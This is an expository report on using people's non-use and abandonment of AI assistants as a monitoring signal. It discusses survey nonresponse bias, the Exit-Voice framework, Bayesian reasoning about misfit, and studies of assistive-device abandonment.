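# Abandonment and non-use as a signal in monitoring deployed AI systems

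## What non-use is and why a developer might watch for it

In research on technology, non-use means not using a system that one has access to. It includes people who never try the system, people who try it and stop, and people who use it for some tasks and avoid it for others. Engineers and sociologists have studied non-use since the 1990s, first with automated alarms and the early internet, later with social media, and now with AI tools. Many non-users never tell anyone their reasons.

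In late 2024 the UK's Department for Business and Trade gave staff 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook and Teams. In the department's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 72% of the 300 staff whose answers the evaluators analysed were satisfied or very satisfied with it. Microsoft's usage figures, which covered every licence holder, show that 64% used the assistant at least once in an average week and 30% on an average working day.

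Both results can be right, since the questionnaire covered 300 people and the usage figures covered everyone with a licence. A third of the staff had not necessarily given up on the tool, because the figures were percentages for the whole group and the evaluators could not tell whether the same people stayed away every week. Still, a developer would think the tool suited the staff after seeing only the questionnaire, but might suspect that it failed many of them after seeing only the usage figures.

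### Forms of non-use

The simplest form of non-use is never-use, in which a person has access to a system but never tries it. Abandonment is stopping after having started. Information systems researchers call this discontinuance, and some use the term more broadly. Du and He (2026), in *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English*, include suspending or reducing use. They distinguish discontinuance from never adopting a technology because someone who stops has first-hand experience to judge by. For the same reason, a developer can probably learn more about a system from abandonment than from never-use. People who never tried it can only have reacted to its reputation or to the trouble of getting started.

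There is no fixed point at which declining use becomes abandonment. Suppose someone opens an assistant every day in October and twice in December. A usage log, the automatic record of when and for what a person used a system, would include those dates but not whether the person has left. The developer has to pick a cut-off, such as thirty days without use, and the number of people counted as having left depends on that choice.

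People also avoid a system for some tasks while using it for others, and this partial non-use is easy to miss even when someone asks about it. *Social media's have-nots* (Page, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 17 American adults who described themselves as non-users of social media. Many of them used it for work, to share or get information, but did not count this because to them using social media meant socialising on it. A log would have listed these people as users. Third-party reports can also be wrong. *Why study technology non-use?* (Baumer, Ames and colleagues, 2015) describes research by Neha Kumar on rural Indian women who kept their phone use largely hidden, in households where men thought they were incapable of using phones or not curious about them.

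A workaround is doing a task by hand or with another tool when the provided system is meant for it. An employee who pastes a contract into a private chatbot because the office assistant handles it badly is working around the office assistant. If the employee stops using the office assistant entirely and relies on the private chatbot instead, they have switched to a rival. In both cases the employee still does the task, so the need remains. A developer who knows only that someone has stopped using the system can't assume this.

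### Older ways of sorting non-users

Everett Rogers, the sociologist whose *Diffusion of Innovations* became the standard account of how new technologies spread, divided discontinuance in two. In replacement discontinuance a person drops one technology to take up a better one. In disenchantment discontinuance a person drops it out of dissatisfaction with how it performs. The two run together in practice, since dissatisfaction is often what sends people looking for a replacement, and neither has room for someone whose need has simply ended. (Other writers use "disenchantment" differently. For Satchell and Dourish, in *Beyond The User* (2009), it means grudging, partial use by people who miss the way things were before.)

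Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology, came to the subject through the internet, at a time when policy-makers tended to assume that everyone offline was waiting to get online. She asked whether a person had used the technology before, and whether staying away was the person's own choice. The answers give four kinds of non-user, which she and two colleagues, Graham Thomas and Tiziana Terranova, discuss in *They Came, They Surfed, They Went Back to the Beach* and which Page and colleagues lay out along these lines:

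| | Never used it | Used it before |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice | Resisters | Rejecters |
| Not own choice | Excluded | Expelled |

A rejecter chose to stop using the system, whereas an expelled user lost the licence, the job or the money to pay. Once they stop, their logs look the same to a developer. Excluded people mostly have no access, so they fall outside non-use as defined here. However, a person can have a licence and still be unable to use the program, for instance because it does not work with a screen reader. Satchell and Dourish would call that disenfranchisement, a term they apply to physical, cognitive, economic and geographical barriers.

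It can be hard to tell whether someone chose to leave, even after a long interview. All 17 people whom Page and colleagues interviewed had stopped using social media to socialise, apparently by choice. Yet some of them wanted its social benefits and felt that emotional and social strains kept them away. The study was small and exploratory, but it gives some reason to distrust any classification scheme or exit questionnaire that allows only "my choice" or "not my choice".

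The same paper lists four kinds of non-user that don't fit well into Wyatt's table. Relapsers stop and come back. Limiters use a system only within bounds they have set. Laggards have not started yet. Displaced users get the benefit through someone else, as when one villager with a telephone passes on messages for the rest. If one person in an office ran everybody's documents through the assistant, the log would show one heavy user, and the others would look uninterested even though they benefit.

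Engineering psychologists use the term "disuse" for neglecting or underusing automation. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people work with automation, distinguished disuse from use and from misuse, which is relying on automation too much. They wrote that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which they traced to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a machine has a fault in one check out of a thousand, and its alarm catches 99% of real faults but also sounds in 5% of checks where there is no fault. In 10,000 checks, the alarm sounds for about 10 real faults and about 500 times when there is no fault. Only about one alarm in fifty is genuine, so an operator who stops listening has correctly learned that most of the alarms are false.

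*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes disuse as under-use, which implies that the tool deserves more use. Non-use implies no such judgement. More use is not always better, because people can also misuse a tool. A doctor who stops consulting a diagnostic tool after finding it unreliable for children has corrected an error, although the usage figures have gone down. Steady use doesn't always mean that all is well either, since Baumer and colleagues point to people who want to give up a technology and for some reason do not.

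### What deployment monitoring watches

Deployment monitoring means watching how an AI system behaves and how people use it after release, to find problems. Developers usually track errors (requests that fail or time out), incidents (events in which the system caused or nearly caused harm), complaints, and ratings, such as thumbs-up clicks and satisfaction surveys.

Errors, incidents, complaints, ratings and survey responses all depend on someone doing something. A request has to arrive before it can fail, and a user has to think complaining is worth the effort. Someone who has stopped using the system produces no errors, incidents or thumbs-down, and a survey of current users will not reach them.

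Departures can also make the remaining figures look better. Suppose 100 people each send an assistant ten requests a week. It fails on 2% of requests from 60 of them and on 30% of requests from the other 40, whose work it suits badly. That makes 132 failures in 1,000 requests, or 13.2%. If the 40 give up, the next week has 12 failures in 600 requests, or 2%, and complaints and bad ratings probably fall as well, even though the assistant has not improved. The developer could notice the drop in traffic, but a growing product may gain more people each month than it loses, and then even the number of active users (those who used the system at least once in a given period) keeps rising.

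There is some historical reason to think non-users are worth hearing from. *How Users Matter*, a 2003 essay collection edited by Nelly Oudshoorn and Trevor Pinch, includes cases in which resistance and non-use helped bring about later improvements in a technology, such as the telephone in rural America. Satchell and Dourish argue more generally that non-use is often deliberate and meaningful. They say designers tend to see non-users as people who will start eventually, a view that gives no reason to ask them anything.

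They also offer a warning, citing Philip Agre's reading of a paper on a system for tracking people around a workplace, whose designers treated staff worries about privacy as a threat to the project and so set out to win the staff over. A developer who counts non-users only to convert them may make the same mistake.

### Rival explanations

A developer might watch for non-use on the theory that people gradually stop using systems that do not fit their needs. Misfit, a mismatch between what a system does and what its user needs in the setting where they use it, is one of at least seven possible explanations for an unused licence.

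- The need has ended. A student passes the language exam and closes the app for good, perhaps very pleased with it; this is good abandonment, leaving because the need was met or is over.
- Something better has come along, or something just as good that was already open on the screen.
- Nobody showed the person how to use the system, or what it could do for someone in that job.
- Policy or cost stands in the way. An employer withdraws the licence or a subscription goes up in price. Unclear rules can have the same effect as a ban, and some staff in the British pilot held back for fear of entering sensitive information.
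- The person refuses on principle. In the same pilot some people would not use the assistant because of its environmental impact. Sweidan and Ejercito (2022) describe organised boycotts as a collective version of this, and note that some of those who join suspend their use only partly or for a while.
- Other demands on the person's time come first. Learning a new tool costs an afternoon, and the afternoon never comes.

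These overlap, and some are hard to separate from misfit. A system that takes hours of training to be useful arguably fits badly with a job that leaves no time for training. People may choose a rival tool because it is cheaper or because it does the work better, and only the second reason is about fit.

In a case from Satchell and Dourish, four people trying to give up smoking agreed to blog about their progress from their phones. None of them managed to quit, and their blogging dropped sharply. "Why would I want to share this with the world?" one of them asked. The need was still there, and nothing in the account suggests that the software broke down. By the definition above this is misfit, because a public diary of progress doesn't suit someone who is making none. A developer who saw only the log might well have supposed that the four had quit smoking and no longer needed the blog. A case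 of four people is weak evidence of how common this is.

Survey researchers have tended to start with a poor fit between user and tool and look at whether it leads people to stop. Du and He questioned 746 Chinese university students who had used AI tools to practise English outside class. Students whose experience fell short of their expectations reported more dissatisfaction and frustration. Both feelings were associated with a stronger intention to stop, frustration more strongly, but that comparison is shaky because the questionnaire as printed uses one identical sentence to measure both. More seriously for this report, the study measured intentions rather than whether students stopped, and its model included only negative reasons for leaving (disappointed expectations, complexity and risk). It did not cover other reasons, such as the exam being over.

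An idle licence is evidence of misfit only if people whom the system doesn't suit leave it idle more often than people whom it does. Suppose a tool suits 80 of 100 licence holders and fails the other 20. If 16 of the 20 leave it idle, and 16 of the 80 do too for other reasons, then the tool fails half of the people with idle licences, compared with a fifth of all licence holders, so the developer is more likely to find misfit by looking at idle licences. But if 64 of the 80 leave it idle, because nobody had any training or a spending freeze cut everyone off, the tool fails a fifth of the people with idle licences, the same as among all licence holders, and idleness doesn't help the developer find the misfit.

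Non-use may reveal misfit that satisfaction surveys miss, depending on who answers them. If the 20 would have answered a survey frankly, the developer could have learned as much from it, and more cheaply.

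## Why satisfaction surveys can miss people who stopped

### Complaining and leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the best-known account of why dissatisfied people go quiet. Someone unhappy with a firm or organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to get things changed (voice). Loyalty makes people less likely to leave and more likely to speak up. People have less reason to complain when it is easier to leave.

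One of his main examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept losing freight to lorries even on very long hauls. The most discontented customers switched first, and they were also the most likely to have pressed for better service. The state covered the railway's losses, so its managers did not have to worry much about the missing revenue. A developer that sells licences to employers is in a similar position until the contract comes up for renewal, because employers pay the same for unused licences as for used ones.

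In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that he had assumed exit generally requires no sacrifice unless people feel loyalty, while voice typically takes time, effort and perhaps money. He had come to think that this underrated voice in some situations, including when people get something out of speaking up.

His original assumption seems to hold for AI assistants. Closing the window takes no effort, whereas rating an answer takes a little and, as *UXBench* (2026) points out, barely helps the user finish the task. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that many AI products ask for details only after a negative rating, so criticising an answer can take more work than praising it.

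People rarely rate the answers an AI gives them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant at Google, for nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The unrated turns didn't necessarily go badly, since most answers probably call for no comment, but a developer can't take a shortage of thumbs-down clicks as a sign that people are content.

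Survey complaints may come largely from people who plan to keep using the product. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) analysed two product surveys in which many users who gave high ratings also left negative comments, and attributes this to their hope that someone would fix the problem. People who have already given up on the product have less to gain from a fix.

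### How far off the average can be

A satisfaction survey has the same weakness if people who have left seldom fill it in. Jelke Bethlehem, in *Working with Response Probabilities* (2020), sets out a formula that survey statisticians use for this. Give each of the n people in a population a chance of answering, r, and a score, Y, which here is 1 if the person is satisfied and 0 if not. The expected survey average is then approximately

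(r₁Y₁ + r₂Y₂ + … + rₙYₙ) ÷ (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

A survey average counts people in proportion to their chance of answering, whereas the true average counts everyone equally. Suppose 1,000 people have access to an assistant, of whom 600 still use it and 400 have stopped. Suppose also that the current users are more likely to be satisfied and more likely to answer.

| | Still use it | Stopped | Everyone |
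|---|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied | 480 (80%) | 80 (20%) | 560 (56%) |
| Answer the survey | 240 (40%) | 40 (10%) | 280 (28%) |
| Answer and are satisfied | 192 | 8 | 200 |

Of the 280 respondents, 200 (71%) are satisfied, but the true figure for the population is 56%. The survey overestimates satisfaction because people who stopped are 40% of the population but only 14% of respondents. Surveying ten times as many people would not help, because the response rates of current users and people who stopped would not change.

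Bethlehem also shows that the error is approximately the covariance of r and Y (a measure of how far the two rise and fall together) divided by the average chance of answering. Here that is 0.0432 ÷ 0.28, or about 15 percentage points. The error disappears if everyone is equally likely to answer, or if the chance of answering is unrelated to satisfaction. If 80% of the people who stopped had been satisfied too, their low response rate would not have caused an error.

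A low response rate makes a large error possible but doesn't guarantee one, and raising the rate can make the error larger. Suppose the developer sends reminders inside the assistant, where only current users see them, and the proportion of current users who answer rises from 40% to 60%. The overall response rate rises from 28% to 40%, but the proportion of respondents who are satisfied also rises, from 71% to 74%, which is further from the true figure.

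Collecting more responses doesn't help much either. Bethlehem describes a Dutch web survey, open to anyone, that about 170,000 people completed in 2006. They made up only 1.3% of the adult population, and he calculates that the survey's largest possible error was more than ten times that of a random sample with a 60% response rate.

The example assumes that satisfied people are more likely to answer, and there is good evidence for this from hospitals. *Patient satisfaction and survey response in 717 hospital surveys in Switzerland* (Perneger, Peytremann-Bridevaux and Combescure, 2020) analysed 166,014 replies from about 351,000 patients. The researchers did not know how satisfied the other patients were, so they looked for the link between satisfaction and replying that best reproduced the response rates of all 717 surveys. For example, if a candidate link gave patients who scored their care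 8 out of 10 a 40% chance of replying, four replies with that score would mean that the hospital had contacted about ten such patients.

In the best-fitting version, patients with scores between 3 and 7 had about a 20% chance of replying, while the most satisfied had about a 70% chance. The least satisfied were slightly more likely to reply than those in the middle. On this estimate, the hospitals' average scores were always too high, and the error was largest at the hospitals with the lowest scores.

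This method assumes that the same link holds at every hospital, and the researchers acknowledge that agreeable people may both give high marks and return questionnaires. They also found that correcting the scores hardly changed the hospitals' ranking, which is reassuring for a developer who only wants to know which of two tools people prefer. But the ranking may be less reliable if one tool has lost far more of its users than the other.

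Lack of interest, apart from any dissatisfaction, may also keep people who stopped using a system from answering surveys about it. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* experimentally tested leverage-salience theory, which predicts that people more readily answer surveys on topics that interest them. Someone who gave up on an assistant in the first week probably has little interest in a questionnaire about it.

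If the developer knows who has stopped, it can correct for much of this. In the example, each of the 240 respondents who still use the assistant stands for 2.5 people, and each of the 40 who stopped stands for 10. Weighting their answers this way gives 192 × 2.5 + 8 × 10 = 560 satisfied people, which is exactly right because, within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied people were equally likely to answer. If the Swiss findings apply to AI tools, satisfied people are more likely to answer, and the corrected figure would still be somewhat high. The developer would also be relying on 40 answers to represent 400 people, so it may be worth contacting some of the other 360 again.

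### From stopping back to misfit

So far the question has been whether a survey misses people who stopped. The developer also needs to know what their stopping means. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, can be used to work this out. Suppose the assistant is a misfit for 30% of the people who have it, and that 60% of those people stop, against 20% of everyone else. Then the proportion of those who stopped for whom it was a misfit is

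(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 = 56%

(This matches the true satisfaction figure in the survey example only by coincidence.) Knowing that someone has stopped therefore raises the probability of misfit from 30% to 56%. The assistant suited the other 44% of people who stopped, and they left for some other reason.

Suppose an employer makes use compulsory. People the tool doesn't suit mostly have to keep using it, so perhaps only 15% of them stop, against 10% of everyone else. Those it doesn't suit then make up only 39% of the people who stopped. That share depends on the ratio between the two rates, which was 3 to 1 in the first case and is 1.5 to 1 here.

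The table adds two more situations. All the stopping rates are invented, and misfit affects 30% of people throughout.

| Situation | Stop, if misfit | Stop, if not | Misfit among those who stopped | Misfit among those still using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| Compulsory use | 15% | 10% | 39% | 29% |
| Free choice, few substitutes | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| Free choice, many substitutes | 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% |

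Stopping is strong evidence that a tool suits people poorly when they are free to stop, still need to do the task, and have few alternatives. People who are free to stop can leave a tool that doesn't suit them. A recurring task also rules out the possibility that they left because they no longer needed to do it. For example, someone who reconciles accounts every month still has to do so after abandoning an assistant.

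If a tool has many substitutes, people will leave it for one that is slightly cheaper even if it suits them, so leaving is weak evidence of misfit. If it has few, people who leave are giving something up and probably have a reason, but some people the tool doesn't suit will keep using it because they have nowhere else to go. In the table, having few substitutes makes stopping better evidence of misfit (77%), but 18% of all the people with access are using a tool that doesn't suit them, compared with 12% under ordinary free choice. Hirschman's theory suggests that these people are more likely to complain, so a developer with few competitors should watch complaints especially closely.

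The result also depends on how common misfit is among all users. If it affected only 5% of them, and the stopping rates were still 60% and 20%, people with misfit would make up 14% of those who stopped. A developer doesn't know the true figure in advance, and a rough guess could be far off.

Even when stopping is strong evidence that something is wrong, it doesn't show what the problem is. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a commentary on Hirschman, makes this point about exit in general, noting that customers who leave may not say precisely what displeased them, so the firm may not learn what to change. People who complain, by contrast, can explain the problem. Non-use can help a developer find the people worth asking, but the developer still has to ask them what went wrong.

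### The case for relying on surveys

One serious argument against watching for non-use is that a good survey makes it unnecessary. It comes from expectation-confirmation theory, which marketing researchers developed and Anol Bhattacherjee adapted to software in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001). Earlier research had mostly examined why people start using a system. Bhattacherjee wanted to explain why they continue, and why some who accepted it later stop.

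In his model, people start with expectations, use the system and compare the experience with what they expected. If it lives up to their expectations, they become more satisfied and find the system more useful. Satisfaction and perceived usefulness then determine whether they intend to keep using it. If this is right, people become dissatisfied before they leave, and a survey could pick this up before a gap appears in the usage log.

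The evidence for the model is fairly good, though limited. *Continuance Intention on Using Mobile Banking Applications* (Vedadi and Warkentin, 2016) describes Bhattacherjee's test of the model on online-banking customers and repeats the test with American students who used banking apps. The data supported all five of the model's links in both studies. The model accounted for 41% of the variation in people's intention to continue in the original study and 67% in the repeat. Questionnaire studies of AI tools have found similar links. In *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026), for example, satisfied teachers were less inclined to stop.

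Both banking studies surveyed only people who were using the service at the time. Bhattacherjee sent a questionnaire to 1,000 customers of one bank, and 122 replied. Vedadi and Warkentin acknowledge that this low response rate could have biased the results and offer their own rate of 48% as reassurance, but a higher response rate among current users still excludes people who have already stopped using the service. Both studies also surveyed people only once and measured their intentions rather than their behavior. *Expectation Confirmation in Technology Use* collected data from 1,113 people at two points in time, which is a better way to study how expectations and experience diverge.

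Satisfaction may also be slow to reflect how well a system works. According to Newcastle University's account of *expectation confirmation theory*, when a technology is complex and its performance is hard to judge, people may base their satisfaction more on what they expected than on what they got. This could easily happen with an AI assistant that writes plausible summaries. But according to the same account, bad experiences affect satisfaction more than good ones, so an obvious failure should show up quickly.

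If satisfaction drives continued use, dissatisfied people are the ones who leave, and a late survey that mostly reaches those who remain will overstate satisfaction. In the worked example, this error would vanish if satisfaction had nothing to do with stopping, because the people who stopped and the people who stayed would be equally satisfied. Someone who believes that satisfaction drives continued use therefore has good reason to survey people early, before anyone has left, and to doubt a survey taken after many have gone.

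A satisfaction survey can replace non-use data only if it reaches people before they stop using the system, or reaches those who stopped as reliably as those who kept using it. People must also answer frankly, and their satisfaction must be a good guide to whether the system suits them. These conditions could hold in a small pilot where everyone fills in a questionnaire in the second week and again at the end. Non-use data adds information if people who leave rarely answer and many of them still need to do the task. That is more likely for a product that has been on sale for a year and shows its feedback form only to current users.

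## Surveys and interviews with owners of assistive devices

An assistive device, such as a walking stick, hearing aid or screen magnifier, is equipment or software that helps a disabled person do something. Health services hand out many of these devices, and since at least the 1990s rehabilitation researchers have asked owners which ones they still use.

Someone may stop using a wheelchair because it suits them badly or because they can walk again, so non-use doesn't always mean misfit. It ought to be good evidence of misfit by the reasoning of the last section, since people who have trouble walking or hearing have to cope with it every day and usually have few other devices to choose from. Petrie, Carmien and Lewis (2018) point out in *Assistive Technology Abandonment* that an assistive device often determines whether someone can do a task at all, so people who stop using one presumably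 have a serious reason.

### What goes with giving up a device

Much of the later work refers back to Phillips and Zhao (1993), in *Predictors of assistive technology abandonment*. They surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities about how they had chosen and obtained their devices, how well the devices worked and whether they still used them. The owners had completely abandoned 29.3% of the devices. They gave up mobility aids more often than other kinds, and abandonment was most common in the first year and after five years of use. Four things went with it:

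- nobody had taken the user's opinion into account when choosing the device;
- the device had been easy to get;
- it performed poorly;
- the user's needs or priorities had changed.

Poor performance is misfit more or less by definition. Ignoring the user's opinion probably leads to misfit, since the user knows things about their home and habits that a therapist does not. Easy procurement is more ambiguous, because a person who gets a walking stick without effort may accept one they hardly need, and loses little by not using it. Staff who receive an AI licence because everybody in the department did are in much the same position.

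Petrie and colleagues report that a change in needs had the strongest association with abandonment. This category includes people who recovered as well as people whose condition worsened until the device no longer helped them, and the device became a poor fit only for the second group. Owners reported both abandonment and its supposed causes in the same survey, so those who had given up a device may have remembered the selection process less favorably.

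Riemer-Reiss and Wacker, in *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities* (1999), took that abandonment rate as proof that many devices fail to meet people's needs. They then telephoned 53 students at an American college and asked whether they had stopped using any devices. The students had given up 51 devices, including six wheelchairs. A student could answer yes because the wheelchair kept breaking or because a leg had healed, and the interviewers did not ask which. The researchers acknowledged that giving up a cane may mean that a person has improved or deteriorated, and they called for studies that separate such changes from faults in the device.

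For *The abandonment of assistive technology in Italy*, Federici, Meloni and Borsci (2016) telephoned people who had received a hearing or mobility device from the Italian health service and asked those who had stopped using it why. Of the 749 people who completed the interview, 134 (17.9%) were no longer using the device within seven months of receiving it. The rate of non-use was 22.4% for hearing devices and 14.4% for mobility devices. According to the researchers' summary in Atlas of Science, *How much does abandonment of assistive technology cost Italy's national health service?*, the most common reason for not using a hearing device was unsuitable design (58%). People who had stopped using a mobility device were more likely to attribute this to their health than to the device or the service.

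Federici and colleagues concluded that most of these devices probably matched their owners badly, because a few months is too short for a device to become obsolete. That is a fair argument against obsolescence, but it doesn't rule out recovery, since many people recover within seven months. The conclusion is much better supported for hearing devices than for mobility devices. Their estimate of waste has the same problem. They multiplied the local health authority's 2013 spending on devices, about €18.8 million, by 17.9% to get a loss of about €3.4 million, which counts crutches that someone used until they healed as wasted money.

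### Satisfaction among owners

The Italian studies give mixed evidence on whether satisfaction predicts non-use. *The use and non-use of assistive technology in Italy* (Federici and Borsci, 2011), a pilot with 104 people who had received a device at least a year earlier, found that 25% of devices were out of use. Non-use was closely related to satisfaction with the device and to shortcomings people saw in how the service had assigned it. In the larger survey, satisfaction with the service did not predict abandonment. The two results are compatible, because someone can think highly of the clinic and still dislike the hearing aid. Similarly, satisfaction with a developer's customer support may not predict whether people stop using its AI system.

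People also abandon devices customised for them. Swisa and colleagues (2026) studied 27 children and young adults with customised devices, and a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, reports that 37% abandoned them, which would be 10 of the 27. Continued use was associated with satisfaction with the product and with a perceived improvement in quality of life. The summary gives no satisfaction scores, so it is impossible to tell whether average satisfaction was high even though more than a third of the group stopped using their devices. In a group this small, two or three families could noticeably change the result. Hoffman and Ault, in *A Retrospective Study of the Use and Abandonment of Assistive Devices* (1996), looked at 15 devices that engineering students had built for individual children and young adults, and found that people abandoned them for much the same reasons as devices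 from other sources.

A larger survey shows how people can report high satisfaction despite having abandoned some assistive technology. Zhou, Richard and colleagues (2025), in *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults*, recruited 501 autistic adults in the United States through an online research platform. The 426 who rated their satisfaction gave an average of 4.06 out of 5. But the question covered only the technology they were using at the time, and participants reported separately whether they had stopped using anything. Someone who had stopped using three reminder apps but still used noise-cancelling headphones could truthfully answer "very satisfied". It is also unclear what some ratings refer to, since only 319 people said they used assistive technology regularly, and 41 of those who explained their rating said they were not using any.

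### Misfit, recovery and change

Ro, An and colleagues (2026), in *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke*, try to separate the two kinds of stopping. They call non-use "abandonment" when it comes from a mismatch between the device and the user or the surroundings, and "discontinuation" when the person no longer needs the device. (This report still uses "abandonment" for stopping for any reason.) The paper also cites a 2020 national survey that asked disabled people in South Korea why they were not using devices they owned. "Brain lesion disability" is the Korean category that includes stroke and cerebral palsy.

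| Reason for not using a device | Physical disability | Brain lesion disability |
|---|---|---|
| It does not suit them | 42.8% | 39.9% |
| Their surroundings make it hard to use | 21.5% | 23.1% |
| Their body changed after they got it | 14.7% | 22.5% |
| It broke and they could not get it repaired | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| They do not know how to operate it | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Other | 8.2% | 8.5% |

The first two reasons fit the definition of misfit used here, and together they account for about 64% of the answers in each group. That share probably overestimates misfit in all non-use. The survey covered only devices that people still owned, so it left out those they had returned, donated or thrown away after recovering. The list also has no entry for "I no longer need it", so people who had recovered would have had to choose a bodily change or "other".

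Non-use was lower in a follow-up of recently discharged patients. Cushman and Scherer (1996), as summarised by Ro and colleagues, contacted 47 adults after they left a rehabilitation ward. Three months later, 42 of their 128 prescribed devices (33%) were not in use. The most common reason, accounting for about half of the non-use, was that the patient had improved and no longer needed the device. The rest came from patients and clinicians disagreeing about how useful or presentable a device was. About 21 of the 128 devices (16%) were therefore out of use for a reason other than recovery.

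The two results differ partly because the Korean respondents had lasting disabilities, while the patients had just left hospital, and people tend to recover fastest in the early months. An unused walker is therefore weaker evidence of a poor fit when its owner has just left hospital than when its owner has had the same disability for ten years.

Even careful interviews don't always distinguish people who stopped using a device because they had improved from people who stopped for other reasons. Ro and colleagues visited ten people at home, on average 13.9 years after their disability began, and asked about every device they had used. All five people who had used walkers had stopped, as had all nine who had used standing frames and eight of the ten who had used ordinary wheelchairs. Improvement was the only reason recorded for walkers, but not for the other two devices. Some people had stopped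 using standing frames because they were too big or too expensive to have at home, and one person still felt a need for the frame after leaving hospital.

The walker cases are also ambiguous. The reason listed in the device-by-device record is that the walker did not fit the user's level of functioning, so the user could not use it. The researchers coded this as improvement, which is reasonable because the walkers dated from early walking practice, but someone who read only the record could easily have coded it as misfit.

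In other, clearer cases, people gave up a device although they still needed help. Three stopped using a brace meant to keep the shoulder in its socket because the weight of the arm hurt their neck and shoulder. Two gave up powered scooters because Korean roads have so many kerbs. One stopped using voice-control software for the home because it did not recognise their speech well.

Recovery may also explain some non-use in Spain, though the evidence is weak. In *Predisposition to the Use/Non-Use of Mobility Aids in People with Neurological Impairment*, Jiménez Arberas, Pousada García and Ordoñez Fernández (2026) studied 80 owners of mobility aids, 14 of whom had stopped or interrupted use, and concluded that non-use went with better perceived health. That conclusion is based on correlations among the 14 non-users' answers, and a comparison of non-users with users found no significant differences.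 Wanting to work or study, feeling frustrated and feeling angry did correlate with stopping, but the questionnaire has 66 items, so if the researchers tested them all, chance alone would produce about three such correlations.

Some theory in this field assumes a cause for abandonment. *Minor Resistance* (2025), a study of the politics of adopting assistive technology, describes a widely used model by the psychologist Marcia Scherer, in which people abandon a technology when it does not match them or their setting, or when they and their setting do not match. A researcher who starts from that model will tend to read every unused device as a mismatch. Reviews of interviews identify more varied reasons for non-use. *Patient and Carer-Related Facilitators and Barriers to the Adoption of Assistive Technologies* (2025) reviews 95 qualitative studies of technology for the care of older people and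 lists barriers that include cost, stigma, poor functionality and a perceived lack of need. Such a review can show that both misfit and lack of need occur, but not how often.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

The studies report rates between about 18% and 37%, and it is tempting to average them. They count different things.

| Study | Whom they asked | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
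| Phillips and Zhao | 227 disabled adults | Devices completely abandoned | 29% of devices |
| Cushman and Scherer | 47 patients, three months after discharge | Prescribed devices not in use | 33% of devices |
| Riemer-Reiss and Wacker | 53 college students | Devices once used and now given up | About 28% of devices |
| Federici and colleagues | 749 health-service users | People not using the device within seven months, including those who never had | 18% of people |
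| Jiménez Arberas and colleagues | 80 owners of mobility aids | People who had stopped or interrupted use | 18% of people |
| Swisa and colleagues | 27 children and young adults | Customised devices abandoned early | 37% |

The figure for the students is calculated from counts by Riemer-Reiss and Wacker, who called the abandonment rate high but gave no overall percentage. They counted 51 abandoned devices and 134 that the students had experience with. The 134 are probably devices still in use, because the students had given up six wheelchairs and only four used one. That would make the rate 51 out of 185, or about 28%. If the 134 included the abandoned devices, the rate would be 38%.

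The percentage of devices abandoned also differs from the percentage of people who abandon a device. Suppose ten people own three devices each and give up nine of the 30, or 30%. If three people gave up all their devices, 30% of the owners no longer use any. If nine people gave up one device each, 90% have abandoned something, but everyone still uses at least two. In face-to-face interviews at a rehabilitation centre in São Paulo, people had abandoned 19% of their products, but 84% of the interviewees still used at least one.

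Some of the rates are inflated because they include people who never used their device. About 40% of the Italian non-users, or roughly 54 people, had never used theirs. The other 80 had tried it and stopped, so the abandonment rate in the sense used here is about 11%. The American students were asked about devices they had used before, which excludes people who never used theirs.

Studies differ on whether replacing a device counts as abandoning it. *From abandonment to adoption* (2026), an article on technology for blind people and people with low vision, counts a person who switches to a qualitatively different type of device as having abandoned the old one. Ro and colleagues do not count a device left idle for more than three months as non-use if the owner has bought a replacement that does the same job. A blind person who puts away a talking colour detector because a phone app now does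 the same thing would therefore count as an abandoner only in the first study. Petrie and colleagues also count such a switch as abandonment, but they call it "good" abandonment and leave it out of their own research.

Most of these researchers found their subjects through clinics, health services or college disability offices, which know about people who received a device from them or kept in touch. Only a fifth of the 3,791 people the Italian researchers contacted completed the interview. The true abandonment rate would be about 28%, rather than 18%, if 30% of the others had given up their device, and about 12% if 10% had.

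Sometimes the survey method excludes the people with the worst experiences. None of the American students reported abandoning a hearing device. Riemer-Reiss and Wacker suggest that students who could not hear well on the telephone may not have volunteered for a telephone interview, which would have left out the people most likely to have a useless hearing device. An assistant that asks for feedback only in a text box similarly misses people who gave up because they found typing difficult.

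Recall is another source of error, because the ten Koreans were describing decisions they had made one or two decades earlier. A caregiver was often in the room, and when participant and caregiver disagreed, the interviewers settled on a single joint answer. Ro and colleagues wanted to know when and why each person had stopped, and they warn that participants may have remembered a gradual or irregular process as more orderly than it was.

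### Where "a third" and "78%" come from

Writers on assistive technology often say that owners give up about a third of their devices, or that a third of owners give up their devices. The closest thing to an original source is Phillips and Zhao's finding that owners gave up 29.3% of devices. Riemer-Reiss and Wacker repeated this accurately in 1999 as almost a third of users' devices, but some later work applies the figure to users instead. According to *Assistive technology acceptance for visually impaired individuals* (2022), a third of all users give up their devices.

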